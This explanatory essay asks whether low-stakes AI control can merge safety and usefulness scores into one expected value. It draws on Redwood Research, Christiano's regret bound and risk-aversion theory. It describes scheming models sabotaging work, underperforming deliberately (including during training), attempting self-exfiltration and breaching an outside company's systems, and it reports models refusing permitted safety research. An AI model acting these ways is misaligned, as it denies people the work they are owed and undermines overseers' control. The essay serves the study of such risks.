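# Scoring safety and usefulness as one number in low-stakes AI control

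## Why AI control usually reports two scores

AI control is research on keeping a deployment of an AI system safe and useful even if the system is trying to subvert it. A deployment puts a model to work on real tasks, such as writing a company's software. The nonprofit Redwood Research introduced the field. Its post *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* proposes that AI companies' safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the models are misaligned (have goals their makers did not want) and deliberately work against those measures.

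The neighbouring field of AI alignment tries to keep models from having such goals, while control researchers plan for the case where a model does have them. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, likened the problem to insider threats in computer security. A bank cannot be certain that every clerk is honest, so it arranges its business so that a dishonest clerk cannot ruin it, but it still wants the clerk's work. The full title of a podcast interview, *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, includes both aims, since it ends with "so we can use it anyway". Control papers usually report a safety score for the first aim and a usefulness score for the second.

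The adversary in control research is a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its overseers would reject while appearing cooperative. A coding assistant would be scheming if it wrote sound code under review only to gain wider access that it meant to misuse. Sabotage is a narrower idea, and means deliberately doing bad work or withholding work. A research assistant sabotages a project if it notices a fatal flaw in an experiment and reports the result anyway. Overlooking the flaw would be an honest mistake, even though the report might be identical.

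In economics and decision theory, the expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a batch of code has a 90% chance of saving ten hours of work and a 10% chance of adding twenty, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or seven hours saved. Expected utility is the same sum, but with each outcome valued by how much it matters to the person deciding, so a disaster can count for far more than the hours or money lost.

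An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option improves one score without lowering the other. Suppose plan A for running a deployment yields 90 units of work at a 5% risk of catastrophe, plan B yields 70 units at 1%, and plan C yields 60 units at 3%. Plan C is off the frontier because plan B beats it on both scores. Plans A and B are both on the frontier, and choosing between them means deciding how much work to give up to reduce the risk.

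### How Redwood defines safety and usefulness

Shlegeris set out the definitions in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. The post is mainly about AI developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Researchers can make these developers' AI safer by finding better techniques, which push the Pareto frontier outwards, so that the same loss of usefulness yields more safety. Alternatively, somebody can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris describes as increasing the safety budget. Both ideas need separate axes for safety and usefulness, because a single score has no frontier, and a developer who tracked only that score would have no budget to set.

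An appendix to the Redwood Research post lists several choices for the two axes. One defines safety as the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the probability that other people cause none, since a developer who moves too slowly may let someone more reckless get ahead. Another defines usefulness as how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, compared with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own AI entirely. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness by as much as a 20% slowdown of all the developer's computing power and staff would.

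Redwood's control research has used a different pair:

- Safety (S) is the expected utility of the deployment if the model is scheming.
- Usefulness (U) is the expected utility of the deployment if the model is not scheming.

These meanings differ somewhat from the everyday ones because each score covers everything that comes out of the deployment, good and bad. A year of excellent work from a scheming model that never finds an opening to do harm raises S, and repeated damaging mistakes by an honest model lower U. S and U therefore measure the same kind of quantity, S assuming that the model is scheming and U assuming that it is honest. Neither score includes the probability that its assumption is true, which is needed to combine them.

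In practice, Redwood's researchers replace S with the probability of catastrophe given that the model is scheming, rather than computing S in full. Lower values of this number mean a safer deployment, the reverse of what a reader would expect from a safety score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the shortcut assumes that if the model is scheming, the risk that it causes a catastrophe dominates the utility of deploying it.

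A little algebra shows how much the assumption has to carry. Write p for the probability that a scheming model causes a catastrophe, L for the loss if it does, and w for the expected worth of everything else the deployment produces in that case. Then

S = w − pL

and the shortcut amounts to ignoring w. That is harmless as long as it does not change which plan comes out ahead. Take two invented plans, one cautious and one permissive, and two sizes of catastrophe:

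| | Cautious plan | Permissive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if scheming (p) | 2% | 3% |
| Worth of everything else (w) | 40 | 90 |
| S when the catastrophe costs 1,000,000 | −19,960 | −29,910 |
| S when the catastrophe costs 1,000 | 20 | 60 |

If the catastrophe causes a loss of a million units, the cautious plan is better by thousands, and a researcher who compared only p would also choose it. If the loss is a thousand, the permissive plan is better despite its higher risk, so comparing only p gives the wrong answer. The two plans are equally good at a loss of 5,000. In general, the cautious plan is better when the difference in p, multiplied by L, is larger than the difference in w. A large L is therefore not enough if the plans are almost equally risky, although for an event on the scale of an AI takeover, which Shlegeris mostly has in mind, L is so large that a tiny difference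 in p is enough.

### Why the scores stayed apart

This shortcut suits the kind of harm that early control work studied. In Redwood's *Ctrl-Z* study, the model was assigned command-line tasks, and the feared event was that it would download and install malware. One such event would count as a failure of the whole deployment. It was also unrelated to how well the model did its tasks, since a model could install the malware whether it completed every task or failed them all. A researcher on the project described safety and usefulness as orthogonal, in the sense that the people playing the adversary did not care how useful the model was, except where usefulness affected safety.

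Researchers have good reason to report an event separately when it is rare, extreme and unrelated to the quality of the work. If they averaged it in with thousands of ordinary tasks, it would barely change the score if counted as one bad task among many, and would swamp everything else if weighted by its actual harm. The shortcut also leaves the scores in different units, since safety is now a probability and usefulness an amount of work. Adding them makes no sense until someone says how much work a percentage point of risk is worth.

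Control researchers also put safety ahead of usefulness. According to *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, the Redwood agenda does so on the conservative assumption that the models are scheming. Two scores suit this priority because a developer can set a minimum level of safety and then look for the most useful arrangement that meets it. An average would let a large gain in usefulness offset a small rise in the risk of disaster without anyone having decided that it should.

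People may also disagree about how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety. Redwood Research considers a developer who cares much less about catastrophic risk than the safety-minded people trying to influence it. Shlegeris suggests that usefulness is then best understood as utility according to the developer's values, and safety as utility according to the values of the people pushing for it. A single score would have to favour one side's values or compromise between them in a way neither had agreed to.

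The two scores can still be combined. Shlegeris also describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety-minded person's values and beliefs but is under pressure to deploy anyway. He points out that some utility function over safety and usefulness describes this developer's choices, however the two are defined. The function is simple if both scores refer to outcomes, but if usefulness means speed, it has to include a model of how speed changes the risk. The case for two scores in high-stakes work is therefore practical. They are easier to measure separately, and reporting both lets whoever makes the decision choose the contentious exchange rate between them.

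### Whose usefulness?

Under the definitions, U describes a model that is not scheming, which is an odd thing for control researchers to measure because they study models that might be. This came up in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written that control makes it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research, so that people can still get useful research from a fairly misaligned model.

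A critic replied that most control research does not try to evaluate how much useful work a misaligned model would deliver. Papers typically count a trial as a win for the defenders if they catch the attacking model, even if a misaligned model would then have delivered no useful work. The usefulness these papers report is the amount of work the defenders can get out of an aligned model.

AI control experiments usually report two scores because they measure safety and usefulness on two versions of a model with different aims. Researchers don't have a model known to be scheming, so they start with an ordinary one. A red team (the people playing the adversary) modifies one version, usually just by instructing it to misbehave, and researchers measure safety on that version. They measure usefulness on the unmodified version, which stands in for an aligned model. In *Ctrl-Z*, the usefulness scale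 ran from 0% for a trusted model, meaning a weaker model that researchers assume is not scheming, to 100% for the stronger model acting honestly.

Another participant in the discussion thought the arrangement made some sense. If researchers measured usefulness on the red team's version of the model, the red team could tell it never to answer correctly, and the score would fall to zero. That result would be uninformative. It would also be a little unrealistic, because developers reward correct answers in training, and this would probably change a model that always failed.

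A researcher from the *Ctrl-Z* project called the critic's account mostly correct but gave a further argument for the practice. In high-stakes settings, the most dangerous schemer attacks rarely and otherwise behaves as an aligned model would. Its ordinary work is as good as an aligned model's, so one usefulness score covers both models (w ≈ U in the notation above).

The critic was not persuaded, because he thought the argument holds only if a company can reliably catch an attack and prevent the next one with almost no disruption. In his example, a company catches its model trying to copy itself to outside servers a few weeks into internal use. Months of panic follow, with retraining, a second and more anxious round of external audits, public accusations that the company is angling for favourable regulation, and new precautions that make the model less useful. All of this might then happen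 again. A scheming model would therefore be worth much less than an aligned one, even if its work was flawless until the day of the attack. The reply conceded that this was a good point, and that the success of such repairs would affect both how useful the model is afterwards and how attractive rare attacks are to a schemer.

The critic's objection is strong against the claim that w equals U. It is weaker against the safety score, which depends on w being negligible next to pL. If a catastrophe is bad enough, S is about the same whether the schemer's ordinary work was worth as much as an honest model's or half as much. Reporting two scores can therefore still make sense in high-stakes work, even if the usefulness score overstates the value of the schemer's work.

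That defence depends on counting the risk of a catastrophe. The *Ctrl-Z* researcher made this point about a second line of work at Redwood, on what control researchers call diffuse sabotage, where the damage is spread over many actions and no small number of them matters much. In this setting, a schemer attacks by underperforming on ordinary tasks, so it has no reason to behave like an aligned model on them. The researcher said that here the team does try to evaluate how much useful work it can get out of a misaligned model that is trying to spoil that work.

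This is the quantity the critic had asked for, and it looks much like a usefulness score. But it is also a safety score by Redwood's own definition, because it is the expected utility of the deployment if the model is scheming. Since no catastrophe dominates the sum, S is just w, the value of the work the schemer delivers, and researchers can state it in the same units as U. If sabotage is just bad work, it is unclear whether safety and usefulness are still two things to measure.

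## What makes a deployment low-stakes

Sabotage amounts to bad work only when no single piece of work can do great harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this condition precise in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A model that drafts product descriptions for an online shop would usually qualify, since a hundred bad drafts would only mean some extra editing, but a model that sets drug doses would not, since one bad dose can kill a patient.

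Christiano wanted to set aside distribution shift, one of the problems that make alignment hard. Models often behave badly on inputs unlike those in their training data, and developers can't anticipate every such input. When the stakes are low, they don't have to, because they can keep training the model on the decisions it actually faces, and its mistakes do little harm while it adapts. The model must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or to seize resources from people, since either would let it escape correction. These are all conditions on the model's surroundings, so a setting can be low-stakes or high-stakes whether the model is scheming or honest.

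### The definition in symbols

Suppose a model receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and responds with outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T], where T is the total number of decisions. Christiano's definition uses three more quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the model outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a limit on how much U[t] can differ between any two outputs, and so on how much a single decision can change.
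- k is the latency, the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on what it has done.

U[t] includes the lasting effects of a decision. If a model deletes the only copy of a customer's records, U[t] falls by the full harm of the deletion, including lawsuits a year later. It excludes harm that would need further bad decisions, because it is calculated as if the model behaves well from then on.

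The low-stakes goal is to achieve a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned counterpart would achieve. The aligned counterpart is a hypothetical model with the same abilities that honestly does its best. The O notation omits a constant multiplier that does not grow with T, and ρk is the most damage possible before retraining. Christiano calls the goal low-stakes because the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition to outline an argument that an AI system could safely do research inside an AI company.

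### Where the bound comes from

The bound comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they are making decisions. Regret, in this field, is how far a learner's total falls short of a benchmark. Write y\*[t] for the output of the aligned counterpart at step t, and take k = 1, so that developers can retrain after every decision. A run in which the aligned counterpart makes every decision has utility U[1](y\*[1]). The actual run has utility U[T](y[T]), because no decisions remain after the last one. The regret is the aligned utility minus the actual utility:

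R = U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T])

(Christiano reverses the sign in one line, but the sum he goes on to use has it this way round.)

The next step is to split R into one loss per decision. Consider a run in which the actual model makes the decisions up to step t and the aligned counterpart makes the rest. Its utility is U[t](y[t]) seen from step t, and U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) seen from the step after. These must be equal in expectation:

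U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1])

Now add up the gap between the aligned output and the actual output at every step:

(U[1](y\*[1]) − U[1](y[1])) + (U[2](y\*[2]) − U[2](y[2])) + … + (U[T](y\*[T]) − U[T](y[T]))

By the equality, the second term in each bracket cancels the first term in the next. Only the first and last terms remain, and their difference is R. For example, suppose an aligned model would earn 30 units over three decisions. The actual model's first output lowers the expected total to 28, its second leaves it unchanged, and its third lowers it to 23. The losses of 2, 0 and 5 add up to 7, which is 30 − 23.

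So far the argument works for any model, however it learns. Christiano then supposes that developers have a perfect objective, meaning they can compute U[t](y) exactly, and that they train the model on it throughout the deployment. They use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reduce its losses on recent examples. If the loss function is convex and the benchmark model stays fixed, then by a standard theorem the total regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as the deployment goes on.

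A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom. A neural network's loss, as a function of its parameters, looks more like a mountain range with many valleys, and gradient descent may settle in one that is far from the deepest. The theorem does not cover this case. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) describes minimising regret as computationally hard when losses are not convex. Its main result recovers the √T rate by assuming that the learner has a procedure that solves the optimisation problem offline. An earlier analysis with the same assumption gave a rate of T^(2/3), which over a million decisions means a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. Nobody has a procedure with that guarantee for large neural networks.

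Christiano acknowledged the gap and gave an informal reason not to worry much about it. If gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, he argued, the failure hurts aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair benchmark is the best model that training can find. Anyone who proposes a way to align models already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. This argument is plausible but falls short of a proof, and Christiano said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it. The choice of benchmark is also debatable, because a developer may care more about how the model compares with whatever would otherwise do the work, such as human staff.

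### How long a deployment has to run

Suppose each task is worth 1, the worst decision wastes exactly one task (ρ = 1), and developers can retrain after every 100 decisions (k = 100). Ignoring the constant, the bound over a million tasks is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 10% of the total value. Over 100 million tasks it is a million, or 1%. Over 10,000 tasks it equals the total value and so guarantees nothing. The fraction at risk is ρk/√T, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The fraction is also proportional to ρ, so if a bad piece of code can destroy 20 times the value a good piece adds, the bound at 100 million tasks rises from 1% to 20%.

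Christiano's formula overstates the effect of latency, at least for convex losses. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the optimal bound for a constant delay as proportional to √(kT), rather than Christiano's k√T. *Online Strongly Convex Optimization with Unknown Delays* (2021) describes a simple way to achieve it. For a delay of 100, the method has 100 separate learners take turns, so that one learner makes decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Feedback on a learner's last decision always arrives before its next turn. Each learner makes T/100 decisions and has a regret of about √(T/100), so their total regret is about 100 × √(T/100), or 10√T. In the example above, this lowers the bound from 10% to 1% at a million tasks and from 1% to 0.1% at 100 million.

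A perfect objective is a much bigger assumption. Developers often cannot tell which decision was best until years later, if ever, so they reward some bad outputs by mistake. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with an error rate ε′, the share of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after successful training. Their version of the bound is

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second part grows in step with the amount of work, and a longer deployment does nothing to dilute it. With ρ and k as before and an error rate of 1%, the two parts compare as follows:

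| Tasks (T) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from lasting errors (ρε′T) | Both, as a share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 1.1% |

Buhl and colleagues add that training gives no such guarantee if the model deliberately underperforms during training. A scheming model's losses might therefore grow in proportion to T without levelling off. The developer could still score the deployment, because an expected value requires only that the losses add up and that no small number of them dominates the total. If a schemer spoils half of all tasks throughout the deployment, the score will reflect the loss of half the value. The condition on ρ and k therefore matters more for a single score than the theorem Christiano built on it.

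### Harm in many small pieces

A low-stakes deployment can still do enormous harm in total, as Christiano acknowledges. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world if people did not understand what the pieces added up to. In a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, he said that by default he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never produce results, and who cannot work out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

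Small harms can add up to a large one, and an expected value can include them all, but somebody has to recognise each harm to count it. A low-stakes setting gives developers time to correct the harms they notice, but it doesn't help them notice more. If each of a million reports is 5% less useful than its readers believe, the deployment has lost the equivalent of 50,000 reports, and none of that loss appears in its records. This loss belongs to the ρε′T part of the bound.

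### Thresholds

Losses are not always proportional to the number of failures. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments to decide whether to adopt a new training method, and the decision changes from right to wrong once 30 of them are corrupt. With 29 corrupt experiments the company loses nothing, and with 30 it loses the whole value of the decision. An evaluator who counted each corrupt experiment as a loss of 1% of that value would record losses of 29% and 30%, greatly overstating the first and understating the second.

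The average error rate predicts expected loss poorly near a threshold. If each experiment independently has a 20% chance of being corrupt, the decision goes wrong about 1% of the time. At 40%, it goes wrong about 98% of the time, so doubling the error rate multiplies the expected loss by nearly a hundred. Even at the same error rate, the loss depends on how the errors are distributed. Across ten such decisions with 100 separate experiments each, a 3% error rate means 30 corrupt experiments. They do no damage if they are spread evenly, three to a decision, but they reverse a decision if they all fall in it.

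Christiano's definition handles this case correctly, though the result is somewhat surprising. If an aligned model took over after the twenty-ninth corrupt experiment, the decision would still be correct, so the definition assigns the full loss to the thirtieth. ρ must then be as large as the value of the whole decision, even though no experiment looks important by itself. An evaluator can make the losses additive again by scoring whole decisions instead of experiments. The deployment is low-stakes if it feeds into many such decisions and each is worth little compared with the total. If all 100 experiments inform one decision on which the company's future depends, the deployment is high-stakes even though each task is small.

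Buhl and colleagues treat safety as a threshold. They define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and compare it with the number of bad actions the system is likely to take in one run. They also assume that every error has the worst consequence available to the system, since nobody can predict what the uncaught errors will be. If a run consists of 2,000 actions and the error rate is 1%, about 20 of them will be bad, which is well below a Z of 200. But if errors from ten separate runs can combine, the total reaches about 200. The margin can also shrink if the system keeps learning during deployment, because it may become capable of more harmful actions, which would lower Z. When the expected number of bad actions is far below Z, a developer can ignore the threshold and add up the value of the work, but when it is close to Z, the score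 should include the chance of crossing it.

### Losses that end the work

A regret bound doesn't help with a mistake that cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most algorithms learn by trying every kind of behaviour and seeing what works. In the standard model, the learner's actions have no permanent effect on its environment. Other models allow lasting effects but usually assume either that the learner can reverse them or that it starts afresh at regular intervals.

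Plaut and colleagues study the case without this protection. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. They multiply these payoffs to get the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, whereas ordinary online learning would add them. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% per step, the average payoff is 99.99% however long the deployment lasts, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is only about 37% (0.9999^10,000). For 100,000 steps, it is below one in 20,000.

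The usual goal in online learning is sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per task goes to zero as the number of tasks grows, even if the total keeps growing. A total regret of √T over T tasks meets this goal, and for 10,000 tasks it amounts to 100 spoiled tasks, or 1%. Nobody would accept 100 catastrophes on the same grounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a much stricter target, subconstant regret, which means that the total extra probability of catastrophe, compared with that of a mentor whom the learner can ask for help, goes to zero.

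They prove that in general a learner must, in the worst case, either consult the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. A learner can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods and the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Its extra risk and the rate at which it asks for help then both go to zero as the deployment gets longer. The learner gets this help before it acts, whereas retraining happens only after the damage.

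A deployment that could end in ruin still has an expected value, but adding up the steps as if they were independent gives the wrong figure. If each of 10,000 tasks is worth 1 and has a 0.01% chance of ending the deployment, scoring them separately gives a total of 9,999. The true expected value is about 6,300, because ruin at step 2,000, for example, also loses the 8,000 tasks that would have followed. Christiano's definition includes this loss in ρ. A decision that ends the deployment at the outset loses all T units, so ρ = T, and the bound ρk√T is larger than the most that can be lost.

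Proportional losses multiply in the same way. Christiano told Filan that failing to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that humanity could not take many 20% losses before it had no potential left. Ten successive 20% losses would leave about 11% of the original potential.

When the total risk is tiny, adding up the risks of each step gives almost the same answer as multiplying the survival probabilities. At one chance in a billion per step, for example, 10,000 steps carry about a 0.001% chance of ruin by either method. A loss can also be permanent without being ruinous. A deleted draft is gone for good, but the next draft can still be written, so the loss can be added to the others like that of any spoiled task. A deployment is therefore low-stakes if the chance of ruin over its whole length, multiplied by the value of everything ruin would destroy, is small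 compared with the value of the work.

### When a few tasks carry most of the danger

Many deployments mix routine work with a few tasks that could go disastrously wrong. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers should treat the two differently. He thinks that less than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, and that safeguarding those would capture much or most of the available benefit. The usual objection to safety measures that use a lot of computing power is that they make AI more expensive, so competitors without them will charge less. Gooen replies that this assumes developers apply the measures to every action.

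If safeguards make 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive, the total cost rises by about 10%. If they apply to 1% of actions, the total cost roughly doubles, so the saving depends heavily on how small the dangerous share is. Gooen suggests two ways to keep that share small. Developers can learn to recognise critical tasks, such as work on frontier models or the migration of a large company's database. They can also arrange the work so that few tasks are critical, as companies do when they give a handful of employees access to the bank account and have everyone else submit requests.

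Gooen is writing about costs, but the same division can serve for scoring. A developer can keep the minimum level of safety for the dangerous tasks alone, as a hard limit on their chance of catastrophe, and let expected value decide the rest. Here are three invented levels of checking, with the value of the other work already reduced by the cost of the checks:

| Checks on dangerous tasks | Chance of catastrophe | Value of other work | Net value if catastrophe costs 1 million | Net value if it costs 10 million | Net value if it costs 100 million |
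|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 95,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | −405,000 |
| Moderate | 0.08% | 90,000 | 89,200 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy | 0.01% | 70,000 | 69,900 | 69,000 | 60,000 |

Each level of checks is best for one of the three sizes of catastrophe, so a single expected value is only as good as the guess at that size. A limit of 0.1% selects moderate checks without such a guess. But it ignores every difference below the limit, and heavy checks would be far better if the catastrophe would cost 100 million. Whoever sets the limit still judges how bad the catastrophe would be, but more roughly and more openly.

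The division works only if someone can tell which tasks are dangerous. A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, since it could mean risk or model capability. The reply gave the example of a production database, especially one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme. Gooen does not expect risk to be spread too widely for safeguards to be concentrated, but he concedes that it might be. If it were, a limit on a few tasks would miss most of the danger. If each of 100,000 routine tasks has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is about 1%, ten times the limit in the example, and a check of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

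Assigned tasks also don't show how high the stakes are, because the stakes depend on what a model can gain access to. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their cybersecurity skills broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI platform. Even a model that tidies spreadsheets is in a high-stakes position if it can reach the company's payment system.

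Restricting an AI's access can also lower the stakes of ambitious work. Buhl and colleagues describe a research agent that would take on questions that might occupy a person for one to three weeks. It would work for a fixed period in a data centre with no outside connection, and developers would then reset everything. They think this setting is plausibly low-stakes, partly because the agent could affect the world only through what leaves the data centre, and partly because they assume it is not extremely superhuman. They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could meet the low-stakes condition, but early systems under careful restrictions might, and these could still do highly consequential work, such as the alignment research needed to make later systems safe.

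## The argument for one number, premise by premise

In a low-stakes deployment, an evaluator can try to replace the safety score S and the usefulness score U with a single expected value. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Sabotage consists of lost or spoiled work, so the harm a model does has the same unit as the good it does.
2. The value of a deployment is the sum of the values of the model's actions.
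3. The stakes are small enough that the developer should care only about the average outcome and can ignore the uncertainty around it.
4. Somebody can estimate how likely it is that the model is scheming, and so how much weight S and U should each get.

If all four hold, the developer should choose the plan with the highest expected value.

### Harm and benefit in one unit

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 coding tasks, each worth 1 unit of work if done well. An honest model does 950 of them well and makes mistakes in the other 50, and each mistake takes 2 units of work to fix. Its output is worth 950 − 100 = 850 units. A scheming model does 600 tasks well, produces nothing useful on 250, and sabotages 150, each of which also takes 2 units to fix. Its output is worth 600 − 300 = 300 units. The company can subtract the harm from the benefit because both are amounts of work. This would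 be harder if the harm were stolen data or installed malware.

Some spoiled work leads to harm that can't be measured well in hours of labour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models working as research assistants inside AI companies would sabotage safety research, which would increase the risk from current and future models. A company could redo a falsified experiment in a week, but if it had already released a dangerous model because of the result, a week of lost labour would be a poor measure of the damage.

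The unit can be risk from future models instead of hours. Honest safety research is valuable because it reduces this risk, and sabotaged research is harmful because it fails to reduce it or increases it. If a sound experiment is worth 1 unit for the risk it removes, a falsified one that adds three times as much risk is worth −3. Harm and benefit can share a unit even if they differ greatly in size, as long as they affect the same outcome.

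This reply is weaker when safety and usefulness affect different outcomes. If a model writes advertisements and leaks customers' addresses, the evaluator has to decide how much the leak counts against the quality of the advertisements, and people who weigh privacy differently will get different scores. The premise therefore suits research and coding, where the main harm from sabotage is worse work, much better than it suits jobs with access to other people's secrets.

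A common unit also lets the evaluator count losses that have nothing to do with scheming. Souly and colleagues found that two of the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with safety research that they called inappropriate or concerning. AISI counts these refusals separately from sabotage because the model is open about them. But the company still doesn't get the work, so frequent refusals by an honest model lower U.

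### Adding up the actions

Expected values add up even when actions depend on one another. If a model has a 50% chance of spoiling each of two tasks, the expected number of spoiled tasks is one, whether the model decides about each task separately or always spoils both or neither. Expected losses can therefore be added up even when sabotage is coordinated, although coordination makes the total much less predictable.

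Adding up the values of separate pieces of work gives the wrong total when the value of one piece depends on the others, as when a program works only if every module does. As with the thresholds in the previous section, the solution is to score whole programs instead of modules, as long as the deployment produces many programs.

The value of a task can also fall as more tasks get done. Redwood Research argues in its post on the safety-usefulness tradeoff that if extra capability is worth less and less to a developer, anything that makes the developer more capable will lead it to spend more on safety. An evaluator who gives every task the same value will miss this effect.

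The error is small when the plans being compared deliver similar amounts of work. Suppose the value of a deployment is the square root of the number of good tasks. A fall from 1,000 tasks to 900 then lowers the value from 31.6 to 30.0. Counting each lost task as worth as much as the 950th gives the same loss to two decimal places, 1.62. For a fall from 1,000 tasks to 300, the same value per task gives a loss of 11.4, when the true loss is 14.3. A constant value per task is therefore accurate enough for choosing between similar plans, but it understates how much worse a scheming model is if it spoils most of its work.

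### When uncertainty costs almost nothing

A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its expected value. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept somewhat less than the expected value to avoid the uncertainty. The difference is the risk premium. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this premium to the shape of a person's utility function for money. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, treat Pratt's paper as the starting point for the next fifty years of research on risk in expected utility theory.

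The lecture notes of Gabaix (2003), in *14.13 Economics and Psychology*, derive the premium for a small gamble. A person with wealth x has an even chance of winning or losing an amount σ, and receives a sure payment Π for taking part. The person is indifferent when

½u(x + Π + σ) + ½u(x + Π − σ) = u(x)

where u is the utility function. For small amounts, the slope u′ and the curvature u″ at x are enough to approximate the left-hand side. The slope has equal and opposite effects on the win and the loss, so these cancel, leaving

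u′Π + ½u″(σ² + Π²) ≈ 0

Since Π is much smaller than σ, Π² hardly matters, and the premium is

Π ≈ ½ρσ², where ρ = −u″/u′

Here ρ is absolute risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the gamble. Economists call the premium second-order because it depends on the square of the amount at stake. If the gamble becomes ten times smaller, the premium becomes a hundred times smaller but an expected loss only ten times smaller, so for small enough gambles the expected loss is practically all that matters.

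Economists often multiply ρ by wealth to get relative risk aversion, which makes rich and poor people easier to compare. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives typical estimates of about 1 from experiments and 1.5 from British insurance markets, although people sometimes make private decisions as if the figure were above 10.

Suppose a developer has wealth of 1,000,000 and relative risk aversion of 2, and one of its model's actions has a 50% chance of losing 10. The expected loss is 5, the variance is 25, and the premium is ½ × (2 / 1,000,000) × 25, or 0.000025. If the model takes 10,000 such actions, the total expected loss is 50,000. If the losses are independent, their variances add up, and the premium for the whole deployment is 0.25, which is too small for the developer to worry about.

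### Samuelson's warning

It is tempting to explain this result by saying that luck evens out over 10,000 actions. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, attacked this idea in 1963. He had offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Samuelson replied that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of a hundredth of the size:

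| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | −$100 |
| 100 tosses, win $200 or lose $100 each | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 |
| 100 tosses, win $2 or lose $1 each | $50 | $15 | −$100 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the result typically strays from its average. Making a hundred full-sized bets instead of one makes an overall loss very unlikely, but it increases the standard deviation tenfold and the worst loss a hundredfold. Dividing one bet into a hundred small ones reduces the standard deviation and leaves the worst loss unchanged.

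Samuelson also proved that if a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to, the person should refuse the whole sequence. After 99 tosses, the person would want to refuse the last one, so an offer of 100 tosses is worse than an offer of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 tosses are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The theorem has a demanding condition, and Samuelson warned against applying it too widely. Someone who refuses the bet today might accept it when richer, and for that person a long sequence could be worth taking. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) argues that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory even if each bet alone is unacceptable.

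Applied to a deployment, Samuelson's point is that taking many actions is no reason to be risk-neutral. In the example, the standard deviation is 5 for one action and 500 for the total of 10,000 independent actions, so the whole deployment is a hundred times riskier than a single action. The premium is tiny because each loss of 10 is tiny compared with wealth of a million. Samuelson accepted this reason, writing that for small enough bets the curvature of the utility function becomes negligible and any favourable bet is worth taking.

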